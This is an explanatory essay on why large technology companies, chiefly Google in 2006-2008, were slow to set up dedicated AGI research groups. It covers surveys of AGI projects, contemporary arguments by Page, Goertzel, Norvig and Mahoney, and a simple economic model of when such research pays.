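# Why large technology companies were slow to start artificial general intelligence research groups, and what pushes them to do so

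## What is a dedicated AGI research group, and how many companies have had one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Building one was among the original goals of AI research, but before about 2023 few of the largest technology companies ran a group whose declared purpose was AGI. They hired many AI researchers and put the results into products. Google attracted the most speculation. In 2006 and 2007, AI researchers and commentators argued over whether it would ever fund AGI research, for which it had the money, computers and data. The reasons large companies waited, and later changed course, mostly concern the economics and organisation of research.

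### What the terms mean, and why a budget depends on them

Most AI is narrow AI, which means software for one kind of task, such as ranking web pages or translating text. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could beat him at chess and perhaps at multiplication, but at nothing else.

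Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Fitzgerald and her co-authors require only that it reason across a wide range of domains, and they point out that such a system need not be advanced. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026) is much stricter, requiring a system to match or surpass people across virtually all cognitive tasks.

This difference determines what a company would be funding. If AGI means breadth, a group can show results fairly soon, such as one program that learns several tasks where earlier programs learned one. If AGI means human-level ability across the board, the result may be decades away, and no manager can say when it will arrive or how much it will cost. Peter Norvig, then Google's Director of Research, joked about this problem in 2007 when he introduced a talk at Google by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own small AGI company.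 *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) retells the joke from memory. Google's co-founder Larry Page had asked whether the company should be doing something about "Strong AI", an older name for roughly the same ambition. Norvig opened the project management software to schedule human-level intelligence for 2030, but first had to modify the software because its calendar didn't go that far.

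This secondhand joke isn't evidence of what Page actually asked for, but the difficulty behind it is real. A project due in 23 years gives planners no milestones to check and no point at which to stop funding it. The looser definition has the opposite problem, because a company can apply it to research it would have funded anyway and call all of it an AGI programme.

### Four tests for a dedicated group

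A dedicated AGI group is a company team with AGI as its stated goal, its own budget and staff, and some protection from product deadlines.

The company has to state that AGI is the group's goal, because almost any AI research looks in hindsight like a step towards general intelligence. The group needs its own budget, or the head of a product division can cut the work in a bad quarter without anyone having decided to abandon AGI. It also needs its own staff. According to Google's *Form 10-K* for 2006, its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company encouraged engineers to spend part of their working time on independent projects. An engineer could have used that time to work on general AI, but such a project has no staff assigned to it and ends when the engineer loses interest. Protection from product deadlines is a matter of degree, and it is the hardest test to apply from outside.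 It depends on whether managers can move the researchers onto the next launch, and how often they do.

DeepMind is perhaps the clearest example of a dedicated AGI research group at a large company. It was already an AI company in London when Google bought it in 2014, so it came with its own researchers and managers. Fitzgerald and colleagues rank it among the four largest AGI projects active in 2020. There is little doubt that it had AGI as its goal and a dedicated staff, but its budget and its separation from product work depended on Google's decisions after the purchase.

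Microsoft Research AI is a doubtful case. The same survey counts it as an AGI project but describes it in its list only as an AI research group at Microsoft, which would fit many laboratories with no interest in AGI. Some of the larger projects mixed AGI work with other work, and for these the survey estimated the size of the AGI portion alone. If Microsoft's laboratory was one of them, it may have employed people who were trying to build general intelligence without giving them their own team and budget.

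### Google in 2006

Google, the company at the centre of the early debate, was very profitable. In 2006, advertisements beside its search results and on partner websites brought in 99% of its revenue of $10.60 billion, up from $6.14 billion the year before. Net income was $3.08 billion. Spending on research and development doubled in a year to $1.23 billion, nearly 12% of revenue, and 3,695 of the 10,674 employees worked in that area. Google also held $11.2 billion in cash and marketable securities. Outside shareholders had little say in how it used the money, because one of its two classes of shares carried ten votes per share. Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and the chief executive Eric Schmidt together controlled about 66% of the votes. Google warned investors that it might therefore take actions that they did not view as beneficial.

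A dedicated group would have been a small expense for Google. The company spent roughly $330,000 on research and development for each employee in that area. At that rate, a group of fifty people, the smallest AGI project that Fitzgerald and colleagues class as large, would have cost about $17 million a year, or two days' profit. Large computing experiments would have cost extra. Even so, neither a shortage of money nor pressure from shareholders explains why Google had no such group.

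Google did employ AI specialists, and its annual report lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the fields in which it wanted to hire the best people. But it used AI for narrow purposes. Google's *2006 Founders' Letter* calls search the heart of the company, then covers books, video, maps, mobile phones and advertising tools. It mentions progress in machine translation, with more than 20 language pairs, but no project in general AI. Goertzel also had the impression after his visit that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. He had talked to only some of the research staff, but his impression fits the company's documents.

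### Two counts of AGI projects

There is no census of AGI projects for 2006 to compare with the case of Google. Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of selected projects. The first attempt to find every active project was *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), a paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which researches threats to civilisation. Baum searched 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and added keyword searches and what he already knew. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

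Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries. They widened the search to include Crunchbase, a database of companies and their investors, and GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. They also took suggestions from readers of the first survey.

The 2020 count included only projects that were working towards AGI at some point between 2018 and 2020. A project had to either describe itself as an AGI project or be trying to build something that the researchers judged to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI well beyond the human level). It also had to show some activity in those three years, even just a blog post or a change to its website. Projects that announced an interest in AGI and did little else were listed in a separate appendix. The researchers admit that these criteria are matters of interpretation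 and that others might classify projects differently.

Most of the increase from 45 to 72 projects comes from better searching. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum had missed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore revised the 2017 figure to 70. They found that 13 projects became inactive over the three years and 15 began. The table gives their figures by type of institution. The columns add up to more than the totals because a few projects belonged to two types.

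| Type of institution | 2017, original list | 2017, revised in 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University or other academic body | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The survey has no category for start-ups. Its private companies range from very small firms to OpenAI, which it also lists as a nonprofit. The number of private companies rose from 32 to 39 between 2017 and 2020, and most of the newcomers were small or medium-sized, with medium meaning at most about 30 full-time people. The survey suggests that long-term AGI research may have begun to yield short-term profits, but it also notes that the general enthusiasm for AI in those years would explain the rise just as well. An increase of seven firms is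 too small to show which explanation is right. The number of academic projects fell because several project leaders had retired or moved to other work.

Large technology companies appear mainly in the row for publicly traded companies, where the count did not change. Judging by the parent companies in the list, the six entries for 2020 are DeepMind (Google), Microsoft Research AI, CommAI (a project within Facebook's AI laboratory), Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and Uber AI Labs. Amazon, Apple and IBM have no entry. These wealthy, established companies therefore accounted for about one in twelve AGI projects. DeepMind was the only one of the six among the four largest projects, alongside OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation programmes in Lausanne.

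Six is also a high estimate. The survey coded each project's purposes, approximate size and attention to safety, but not whether it had a separate budget or whether its staff were exempt from product work. DeepMind comes closest to meeting all four tests. Some of the other five may have been general AI laboratories with AGI as one of their interests.

### What the counts leave out

Both surveys relied on published information, most of it in English, and describe their totals as lower bounds, most obviously because they could miss secret work. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 without any public trace at the time, and they inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020. That estimate applies to young firms that start work before they put up a website. It is of little use for large companies, which can run a confidential project for years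 and never need to announce it. Military programmes can also be secret. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that any armed force was pursuing AGI as a major strategic aim, but they left classified work outside their study.

The larger omission is probably general research that went by another name. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, unless those groups said outright that they were trying to build AGI. So many laboratories used deep learning by 2020 that including them all would have swamped the list. But under this rule, two groups could do nearly the same technical work and only the one that stated AGI as its goal would count. This hardly affects the number of dedicated groups, since a dedicated group must state that goal anyway, but it makes the number much less reliable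 as a measure of how much companies were spending on research that could lead to AGI.

The 2020 survey found only five AGI projects based in China. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, examined scientific papers that Chinese researchers published between 2018 and 2022. Most of these concerned routine applications, but the study also found a significant body of work on technologies that could be precursors of AGI. Counts of papers and projects aren't directly comparable, and work on a precursor isn't necessarily an attempt to build AGI. Still, the list of projects alone understates the activity in China, and the same may be true of large companies elsewhere.

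By late 2026, it is no longer unusual for the largest companies to say they aim to create AGI. Wikipedia lists Google and Meta, along with OpenAI and xAI, as companies with this goal. Google pursues it through Google DeepMind, and Meta through a group named for superintelligence.

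## What was argued in 2006 and 2007 about whether Google would build AGI?

Google announced no AGI group in 2006 or 2007, so outsiders judged its intentions from speeches, a leak and conversations with its staff. Larry Page had been talking publicly about artificial intelligence for years. In October 2000, when Google had about a quarter of the search market, he told an interviewer that artificial intelligence would be "the ultimate version of Google", according to Fortune (2025). In May 2002 he told an audience at Stanford University that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to a book in O'Reilly's online library. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would mean solving artificial intelligence as a whole. According to the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002), Page reasoned that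 search means answering any question, and that a machine that can do this can do basically anything.

The people who argued about Google in 2006 and 2007 mostly accepted that Page meant what he said, but they disagreed about whether work on search could lead to general intelligence. If it could, Google hardly needed a dedicated AGI group, because its search engineers were already working towards that goal. Otherwise, the company could improve search for decades and end up with only a very good search engine.

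In 2004 Craig Silverstein, Google's technology director, told the news site CNET that he wanted computers to become as smart as a reference librarian, and that this would take "about 200 to 300 years", probably nearer 300. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted the interview that May on the blog Language Log. Silverstein pointed out that AI researchers in the 1960s had expected computers to understand language by then, and that the field was still not much closer. He also joked that he wouldn't be alive for anyone to contradict him, so this was not a careful forecast, but a blogger on the ibiblio site reported that he gave a figure of about 300 years on another occasion too. His goal was in one respect easier than AGI, because he thought that even a fully intelligent computer might have trouble with human emotions. A company that shared his view would have had no reason to start an AGI group in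 2004.

### The scanned books

The best-known evidence for a hidden AGI project is a remark that George Dyson, a historian of technology, heard at Google in October 2005. Google engineers had invited him to speak on the 60th anniversary of John von Neumann's proposal for a digital computer. Google was then scanning whole libraries, and a group of publishers had sued to stop it. After the talk, one of Dyson's hosts told him that Google was not scanning all those books for people to read: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson (2005), in *Turing's Cathedral*, did not name the host. He compared the company to a medieval cathedral two centuries before its completion, with everyone carving a stone and no visible architect.

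Besides the anecdote, Dyson offered a theory of how something intelligent might develop at Google without anyone having designed it. An ordinary computer finds data by its exact address in memory, so one wrong digit can stop the program, whereas a search engine takes a fragment of content and returns whatever matches it. Dyson expected that once Google had mapped the digital world by content, programmers would write code that used the map to find and act on other code, much as molecules in a living cell act on whatever suitable molecules they meet. He suggested that possible signs of a true AI would be unusual accumulation of wealth and an insatiable demand for information, storage and processing time. Google showed all of these in 2005, but so would any search company that was growing quickly. Dyson himself said the idea could not yet be tested.

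The host's remark is weak evidence, since "an AI" can mean a narrow program as easily as a general one. A translation program, for example, also learns from books, and Norvig (2006) explained in *Making a difference* that Google's translation specialists had joined the company to work with the largest collection of text ever assembled. The host may also have been expressing a private hope or teasing a visitor.

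The story spread anyway. Chris Taylor used it in *Google Is God*, a satire for the magazine *Business 2.0* set around 2105, in which Google's pattern-recognition software becomes aware of itself in January 2072 and takes charge of human evolution. Taylor telephoned Dyson for a footnote, and Dyson told him it was possible that Google was already a machine more intelligent than people can understand. In February 2006, members of WebmasterWorld, a forum for people who run websites, were asking whether the book scans meant that Google was making an AI. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Building Out Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), most of them thought, more safely, that AI would play a huge role in future web search.

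### Page in London, May 2006

Page returned to the subject at Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2006. He said that search was probably only 5 percent complete, and that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything in the world". He told the British broadcaster Channel 4 that computer scientists call this artificial intelligence. Battelle (2006) relayed Channel 4's report in *When You're Worth More Than Ten Billion…*. Page also said that many of Google's systems already used learning techniques.

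Accounts differ on whether Page gave a date. Futurismic's *Google Makes Big Promises* reported that he said AI for search could be only a few years away, and Ben Goertzel understood him the same way. In *Inside the Google mind*, on his blog Rough Type, Nicholas Carr relied on a summary in which Page refused to predict when Google would reach its goal. Both accounts may be accurate if Page said that AI might arrive within a few years and then declined to commit to a date.

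John Battelle, a journalist who had written a book about search, suggested that a man worth more than ten billion dollars might find solving the Turing test more exciting than next quarter's figures. (A machine passes this test if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human.) This was one of the better arguments that Google would build AGI. It does not depend on AGI being a good investment, because Page, Brin and Schmidt had the votes to fund it anyway. But it explains only why Page might have wanted an AGI project, and he could have wanted one for years without starting it.

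### The leaked goals

In October 2006 Philipp Lenssen, who ran a blog about the company called Google Blogoscoped, obtained two internal papers, "Big Goals and Directions - 2006" and "Objectives and Key Results - Q3 2006 Company OKRs". He described their contents without publishing them. The goals included "the world's top AI research laboratory", which looked like confirmation that Google meant to build AGI. eWeek, a trade magazine, listed the laboratory among Google's biggest goals, between a search tool for employees and the removal of spam.

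Lenssen's own description is more modest. He wrote that Google wanted the laboratory in order to be the best in search. Mehta (2006), in *Google's Plans leaked*, reposted his account at length, and Search Engine Journal's *Leaked Google Documents Outline Internal Company Goals* quoted the same passage. Google also planned to pursue that goal by removing spam in the top 20 languages, making the collected information more accurate and improving the user interface. The laboratory might have had its own staff and budget, but it would not have been a dedicated AGI group, because its stated goal was better search.

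Lenssen also noticed that almost every goal in the papers had a number attached, even one as vague as the happiness of Gmail users, which Google set at 70%. Another instruction was to count the company's products and cut the total by 20%. He reported no headcount, budget or deadline for the AI laboratory, though he was paraphrasing and may have left them out. The laboratory he described looks more like an aspiration than a project with people assigned to it. Someone brought up the laboratory the following year in the comments under Goertzel's post, and the reply was that Norvig's remarks made it clear Google meant narrow AI.

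### Page's argument for computation

Page made his most specific claims about AI in a February 2007 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He predicted that it would come from "a lot of computation" and would not depend much on clever algorithms worked out at a whiteboard. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) lists the main points for readers interested in brain-inspired computing, Modha's field at IBM. *Google Founder: AI Will Be Solved by Brute Force* (James Bowery, 2007) transcribes the passage from a video.

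The argument starts from the size of the human genome, which Page put at about 600 megabytes when compressed. The figure is plausible, because human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, which gives 750 megabytes before compression. Page said the compressed genome is smaller than a modern operating system such as Windows or Linux, and that it includes the instructions for building the whole body and starting up the brain. He guessed that the brain's algorithms therefore can't be very complicated, and that most of what makes people intelligent must be the amount of computation the brain performs.

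Several readers objected when Battelle posted the video in *Larry Page on AI*. One suspected that Page had confused the amount of data in DNA with the memory and processing power of a brain. The same reader added that DNA is not the program that runs a mind, and that an embryo needs many developmental cues from outside the genome. This second point weakens Page's argument, because the size of the genome at best limits the complexity of the brain a child starts with, and everything the child learns is added to that. Page had a partial answer, since he expected Google's system to draw on everything on the Web. But even a short program can be very hard to find, so knowing that the brain's design fits into 600 megabytes does not tell a programmer what to write.

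Page then made the statement that believers could quote most easily: "We have some people at Google who are really trying to build artificial intelligence." He said they were trying to do it on a large scale, although very few people anywhere worked on the problem, and that AI was not as far off as most people thought. Page was in a position to know, but he went straight on to say that a search engine with the perfect answer to any query would be artificial intelligence, and that Google was getting incrementally closer to it. He may have meant only the company's search and language researchers. One of Battelle's readers pointed out that Page had never said which type of AI he meant, and another that Google could easily claim to have achieved AI if it never defined the term.

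### The argument on the Hutter Prize list

Bowery had posted his transcript to an email list for the Hutter Prize, a contest for programs that compress text. The contest is relevant to AI because a program that predicts the next piece of a text well can also store the text in less space, so compression measures how much the program has learned about language. Matt Mahoney, who ran a similar test on a larger body of text, replied that he tended to agree with Page. He thought Google had the money, the brains, the computing power and the motivation. Even if nobody at Google cared about AGI for its own sake, the company wanted to answer questions put in ordinary language, choose more relevant advertisements, detect spam and pornography, and make pictures, sound and video searchable.

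Mahoney also explained why a company with enough data might do without clever algorithms. To judge whether a sentence makes sense, a program could analyse its grammar and meaning, or it could look for the same words in the same order in a huge collection of text. He estimated that exact matches run to about three words with a gigabyte of text and about five with ten terabytes. He wrote that this is not AI but gets closer, and asked why Google wouldn't make up for an inefficient method with brute force if it could. One possible reason is that, by his own estimates, 10,000 times as much text lengthens the match by only two words. A company that relied on exact matches alone would run out of text long before it could match ordinary sentences, so it would need a program that could generalise from what it had seen.

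Bowery made much the same objection in theoretical terms. He argued that looking things up in enormous tables would not give Page his perfect answer unless Google had first derived the tables from the shortest program consistent with the contents of the Web. He relied on the idea that the best theory of some data is the shortest program that reproduces it. On this view, a company still has to discover the theory, and computing power helps only with the search for it. Bowery considered letting contest entrants compute such tables in advance, but he worried that this might take the computing resources of a Fortune 500 company.

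Mahoney had also written that Google was working with Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp paid people to enter everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Bowery answered that this method was nearly the opposite of a program that learns for itself. Mahoney then conceded that he did not believe in Lenat's approach either. The only evidence he offered that Google was working with Lenat was a talk Lenat had given there.

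### Goertzel's case against

Goertzel had better access to Google than most of the people speculating about it. He spoke there on 30 May 2007 and wrote *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* later that week. Before the talk, he told Norvig that some of his acquaintances in AGI research suspected Google had a top-secret project, which prompted Norvig's joke about scheduling human-level intelligence for 2030. The joke continued with a colleague adding a Macintosh version to the plan within an hour, due 90 days after the first item.

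Goertzel took the 2030 date half seriously and suspected that a goal 23 years away was a polite way of leaving AGI to other people. Norvig told him that he saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up everyone's work, including that of future AGI researchers. Still, 2030 is much earlier than Silverstein's estimate of two or three centuries. A manager who expected human-level AI in 23 years might well assign a few people to it, while one who agreed with Silverstein would see no reason to.

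Goertzel's main argument was about Google's culture. A friend of his, also an AGI researcher, had interviewed at Google and found the interviewers much more interested in his programming than in his research. The friend concluded that Google had more than enough money and engineers but too few thinkers, and would produce a collection of smart algorithms that relied on a mass of raw data. Goertzel agreed. Google hired great coders, and its approach to AI started from the data it held, such as web text, ad clicks and maps. He thought AGI was a conceptual problem, and that good code and plentiful data would be of little use until a team understood how thinking works.

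In his view, Google could easily have afforded to start a group at any time, but its character as a company stood in the way. Firms become large by concentrating on practical things that make money quickly, and any AI they use along the way is narrow. These habits had made Google rich enough to pay for AGI research, but they also made it unlikely to do that research well. He therefore predicted, seven years before Google bought DeepMind, that if the company ever got an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it". A purchase would bring in a team with its own habits, which Google would have found hard to create by hiring one programmer at a time.

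Goertzel had a stake in the question, since he admitted that his own company, Novamente, was better off while Google stayed away. He also held that AGI depended heavily on a clear understanding of cognition, which Novamente claimed to have, and much less on computers and data like Google's. Some of his evidence was thin, since it came from one visit and one friend's job interview. But he had looked for signs that he was wrong and asked his readers to send him any. He could not rule out a secret project, but it would have required dozens of research staff to hide it convincingly, or a hidden office that they knew nothing about.

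One of his readers had asked Google's translation service to translate a sentence about a boat going through a lock, and it used the Spanish word for a door lock. This reader argued that if Google were working on AGI, its translations would show some grasp of context. The example shows how narrow Google's products were, but research can take years to reach a product. Another reader, who had watched many of Google's recorded technical talks, expected the company to avoid the risk, wait until AGI had produced something concrete, and then buy the technology, often just to get the people.

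Page and Goertzel drew opposite conclusions about Google. If AGI needed mainly computation and data, Google was the best place in the world to build it, and its preference for programmers over theorists did no harm. But Google's advantages would help little if AGI first needed a theory of cognition. In 2007 neither man could point to a working system that settled the question.

### Norvig in September 2007

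Norvig gave his own views that September at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman AI. According to an attendee's report, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he said that he was used to predicting improvements of 1% or 2%, whereas predictions of AGI involve jumps of 100% or more. He had searched academic papers since 1968 for "AI" together with the phrase "unlike previous", and found that researchers claimed novelty at about the same rate throughout. He took this as a sign that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery. The method is crude, because researchers call their work new whether or not the field is advancing quickly, and a real breakthrough might not change how often they use the phrase.

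He also listed what AGI would require. The first two items were probabilistic first-order logic, which is a way of reasoning about objects and their relations when the facts are uncertain, and a way to represent and solve problems at several levels of detail. The third was the ability to learn over both of these from lots of data, continuously and efficiently. The list does not fit Goertzel's picture of Google very well, because although it includes data, Norvig put two unsolved conceptual problems first.

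The attendee concluded that, if Norvig had authority over the direction of Google's products, Google would go on improving them and "leave the breakthrough innovation of AGI to others". Norvig did not say this; the attendee inferred it from his temperament.

Someone in the audience asked whether Google's huge systems had shown any surprising emergent behaviour, meaning complex patterns that arise from many simple interactions. This was close to Dyson's idea of an intelligence that nobody had designed, and Battelle had explored a similar idea in his book. *Google co-evolving with the Web* (Farber, 2007) reports Norvig's reply that everyone had been surprised by "how game theoretic it is". Google had copied and indexed the Web, expecting only to observe it, but the Web and the company were now changing in response to each other, an emergent effect that has little to do with a mind.

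### Mahoney's second thoughts

In September 2008 Mahoney used Google's incentives to support a gloomier conclusion. A contributor to an email discussion among AGI enthusiasts had proposed dividing a billion dollars or so into small grants for every approach, to find the "low hanging fruit". Mahoney replied that researchers had already picked it by the early 1960s. By then, he wrote, they had neural networks, machine translation, game-playing programs, theorem provers, and handwriting and speech recognition, and most of what followed was incremental. He added that Google and Microsoft had strong incentives to develop AI and billions to spend on it, so maybe the problem really was hard.

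This argument helps correct explanations that rest entirely on culture or short-sightedness, because a company can have good managers, patient owners and a strong interest in AGI, and still not fund it because nobody knows how to proceed. But the companies' failure to build AGI is evidence of its difficulty only if they were seriously trying, and Goertzel thought Google was not. The difficulty of AGI and the shortage of attempts could also reinforce each other, since managers avoid problems that look hopeless, and those problems keep looking hopeless while few people work on them.

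### Claims that later events could test

People who expected Google to build AGI, or thought it well placed to do so, made these claims:

1. Google already had people trying to build AI on a large scale (Page, 2007). Internal records or the accounts of former staff could show whether they formed a team, and whether its goal was AGI or better search.
2. AI would come mostly from computation, with fairly simple algorithms (Page, 2007). The claim fails if the first broadly capable systems depend mainly on a new theory of cognition.
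3. Improving search would lead step by step to general AI (Page, 2002 and 2007). The origin of Google's most general systems bears on this: they may have come out of the search business or from researchers outside it.
4. Search, advertising and filtering gave Google enough reason to pursue AI (Mahoney, 2007). If so, the company should have increased its spending on general methods even without a rival to fear.

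The doubters made these:

5. A computer would need 200 to 300 years to match a reference librarian (Silverstein, 2004). One such computer before 2204 refutes it.
6. A company that hires for coding skill and starts from its data will produce useful narrow AI but no AGI (Goertzel, 2007).
7. Google could start an AGI group at any time for a trivial sum (Goertzel, 2007). The budgets of later groups show whether a serious attempt stayed that cheap.
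8. If Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it (Goertzel, 2007). A bought team that builds an AGI years later, with Google's money and computers, would be a borderline case.
9. Google would leave the breakthrough to others (the attendee at Norvig's talk, 2007).
10. Large companies had no AGI because the problem was hard, since they already had the money and the incentives (Mahoney, 2008). A quick success by a much poorer group would count against this.

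## When would AGI research pay for the company that funds it?

Google could easily have afforded an AGI group, as Goertzel pointed out, but the research might still have been a bad investment. The return would have depended on how much the group improved Google's chance of getting AGI, how long success took, and how much of the value Google could keep.

### The investment rule

Let V be the total value of AGI, in dollars, to everyone who benefits from it, counted in the year it arrives. The company that builds AGI will not collect all of V, because competitors will copy parts of the technology and many customers will pay less than AGI is worth to them. If the company keeps a share s of V, it will receive s × V if it succeeds.

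Success is uncertain, so the company has to multiply this amount by Δp ("delta p"), the chance that it gets AGI if it funds the group minus the chance that it gets AGI if it doesn't. A company that expects to buy or copy someone else's system cheaply has a small Δp, even if its own researchers are excellent.

The payoff also comes late. If the company can earn a return of r per year on other investments, a dollar that arrives in T years is worth only 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. Future spending shrinks in the same way, and adding up each year's discounted spending gives the present cost, C. The company should fund the group if

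Δp × s × V / (1 + r)^T > C

Managers who raise r because the project will probably fail are counting the same risk twice, since Δp already includes the chance of failure. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a risky activity is worth undertaking if its expected return exceeds the market rate, however widely the outcomes vary. But he expected companies to tend to avoid such activities because they can't buy insurance against a failed invention, as a payout for failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow thought the best remedy available to private business, though an imperfect one, was a large corporation with many research projects, each small relative to its revenue, so that it "acts as its own insurance company". Google in 2006 fits this description well.

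### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that in 2007 Google had set up a group at $50 million a year for ten years. That would have been 4% of its 2006 research and development budget, enough for about 150 people at that year's rate of research spending per employee. Suppose also that success would come after 23 years, in line with Norvig's half-joking date of 2030, and that V is $1 trillion.

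At a discount rate of 12%, the ten years of spending have a present cost of about $283 million. Discounting the trillion dollars over 23 years divides it by 13.6, to about $74 billion. Dividing the cost by this value gives a break-even figure of about 0.38% for Δp × s. If Google could keep all of the value, the group would have to raise Google's chance of getting AGI by about 0.38 percentage points to break even.

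At a 25% discount rate, the present cost falls to about $179 million, but the present value of the trillion dollars falls to $5.9 billion, so Δp × s has to reach 3.0% for the research to break even. The next table shows how much the group would have to add to Google's chance of success if Google kept only part of the value.

| Share of value kept (s) | Break-even Δp at 12% | Break-even Δp at 25% |
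|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.77% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 30% |
| 3% | 13% | over 100%, so never worth funding |

Cost alone therefore did not rule out the project. A manager who discounted future returns at 12% and expected the company to keep a tenth of the value should have approved it if they thought the group would raise the chance of success by five percentage points, but not if they thought it would raise it by only one.

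The expected date matters even more than the table suggests. Silverstein's estimate starts at 200 years, and at a 12% discount rate, a trillion dollars received that far in the future is worth about $143 today. No plausible Δp or s would make the investment worthwhile, so Silverstein and Norvig could have agreed on everything except the date and still reached opposite decisions.

Passing the test is also not enough if the same people could make the company more money on other work. Advertising brought Google about $10.5 billion in 2006, so a 1% improvement was worth about $105 million a year. If the 150 people could have produced that gain for ten years, the extra revenue would have had a present value of about $590 million at 12%. If we treat all of it as profit for simplicity, Δp × s would have to reach about 0.8%, double the earlier figure, before AGI was the better use of their time.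 With a 5% improvement, it would have to reach about 4%. Google could have avoided the choice by hiring a second team, but only if it could find another 150 people of the same quality. For a rich company, the salaries of a research group matter less than the other work its members could have done.

An essay that the Chinese publisher Caixin (2019) ran in translation argued that quick successes with machine learning might hide how hard it is for a profit-making company to manage long-term research. Large companies were then hiring many machine-learning experts, who could quickly pick "low-hanging fruit", for example by optimising auctions or advertising. The essay predicted that corporate research would not return to its former glory. Most of the large AGI groups did not exist yet, and their growth since counts against that forecast. But the essay's account of why companies are tempted to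 put their AI specialists on advertising fits Google in 2006.

The example favors the investment in one respect, because it assumes ten years of modest spending followed by thirteen years of waiting at no cost. If finishing the work took another $5 billion a year for the last five years, and Google had to commit to that spending at the start, the break-even figure at 12% would rise from 0.38% to about 3.6%. No sensible company would make that commitment in 2007. It would start small and decide later whether to spend more, and the simple rule leaves out how that option changes the calculation.

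### A small start with the right to stop

Option value is what a small investment is worth because it lets a company choose later whether to make a larger one. Suppose a pilot project costs $30 million and a full programme costs another $250 million. The approach has a 10% chance of being sound, in which case the full programme brings the company $1 billion on average. Otherwise it brings nothing. All amounts are present values.

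A company that commits to both stages at once spends $280 million for a 10% chance of $1 billion. That chance is worth $100 million, so the company should expect to lose $180 million. If the pilot reveals whether the approach is sound, the company can spend $30 million on the pilot and stop there nine times out of ten. One time in ten it continues and makes $750 million after paying for the second stage. Its expected gain is $75 million minus $30 million, or $45 million. The technology and the odds are the same in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from not spending $250 million when the pilot shows that the approach won't work.

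Arrow argued that at the start of research, nobody has good grounds for preferring one line of investigation to another, so it makes sense to begin with many and drop the less promising ones as evidence accumulates. By this reasoning, Google might have done better with five groups of ten people than with one group of fifty.

But the right to stop is valuable only if the pilot is informative. Suppose that half of the hopeless approaches also look promising after the pilot. Encouraging results would come from a sound approach only 18% of the time, and continuing would be worth about $182 million on average, less than the $250 million it costs. The company should stop regardless of the result, so it has spent $30 million on a pilot that could not change its decision.

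AGI research in 2007 was probably closer to this second case. A three-year project could have produced a good demonstration without showing whether Page or Goertzel was right about what AGI needed. AI programs had often done well on small problems and then failed on larger ones. A pilot becomes much more useful once researchers can predict a larger system's performance from small experiments, because the company can then drop a bad approach before spending much on it.

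A company can also spend nothing while it watches other people's pilot projects, then buy the one that works, as one of Goertzel's readers expected Google to do. This is attractive as long as the successful team is for sale at a reasonable price and no competitor buys it first.

### Why a company keeps only part of the value

In economics, appropriability (s in the investment rule) is the share of an invention's value that the company that paid for it can keep. The rest, which goes to rivals and the public, is the spillover. The economist Richard Nelson explained in a 1959 article why the share a company can keep is often small for basic research. Such research mostly helps people make later inventions, whose range is often wide but unpredictable. A company that pays for the research may find that its most valuable use is in an industry the company isn't in. Much later, in *Reflections on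 "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson thought that many of the article's points had held up, but that one had not, because inventors can sometimes patent the results of basic research and have done so.

Arrow traced the problem to the properties of information as a product. Someone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost and become a competitor of the seller. Buyers also can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A company can instead use a discovery only in its own products, but doing so usually reveals part of it, and employees who know the rest can leave for other firms.

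Patents let a company charge only some of the people who benefit from its research. Arrow gave the example of a researcher who discovers, after elaborate tests, that some metal resists high heat. The tests benefit everyone who uses the metal for that reason, as well as any inventor who hears of the result and decides to examine chemically related metals. A patent system that made all these people pay their proper share would be impossibly complicated. Arrow therefore expected private companies to spend too little on research, especially basic research, which serves only as an input to other research.

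Much of the output of an AGI group, at least in its early years, would be findings that rivals could also use. If the group finds that one way of training a network generalises better than another, that can be worth a great deal to a rival, who needs only to read the paper or hire one of the researchers. For example, Google published the Transformer, a network design, in 2017, and its competitors then built on it.

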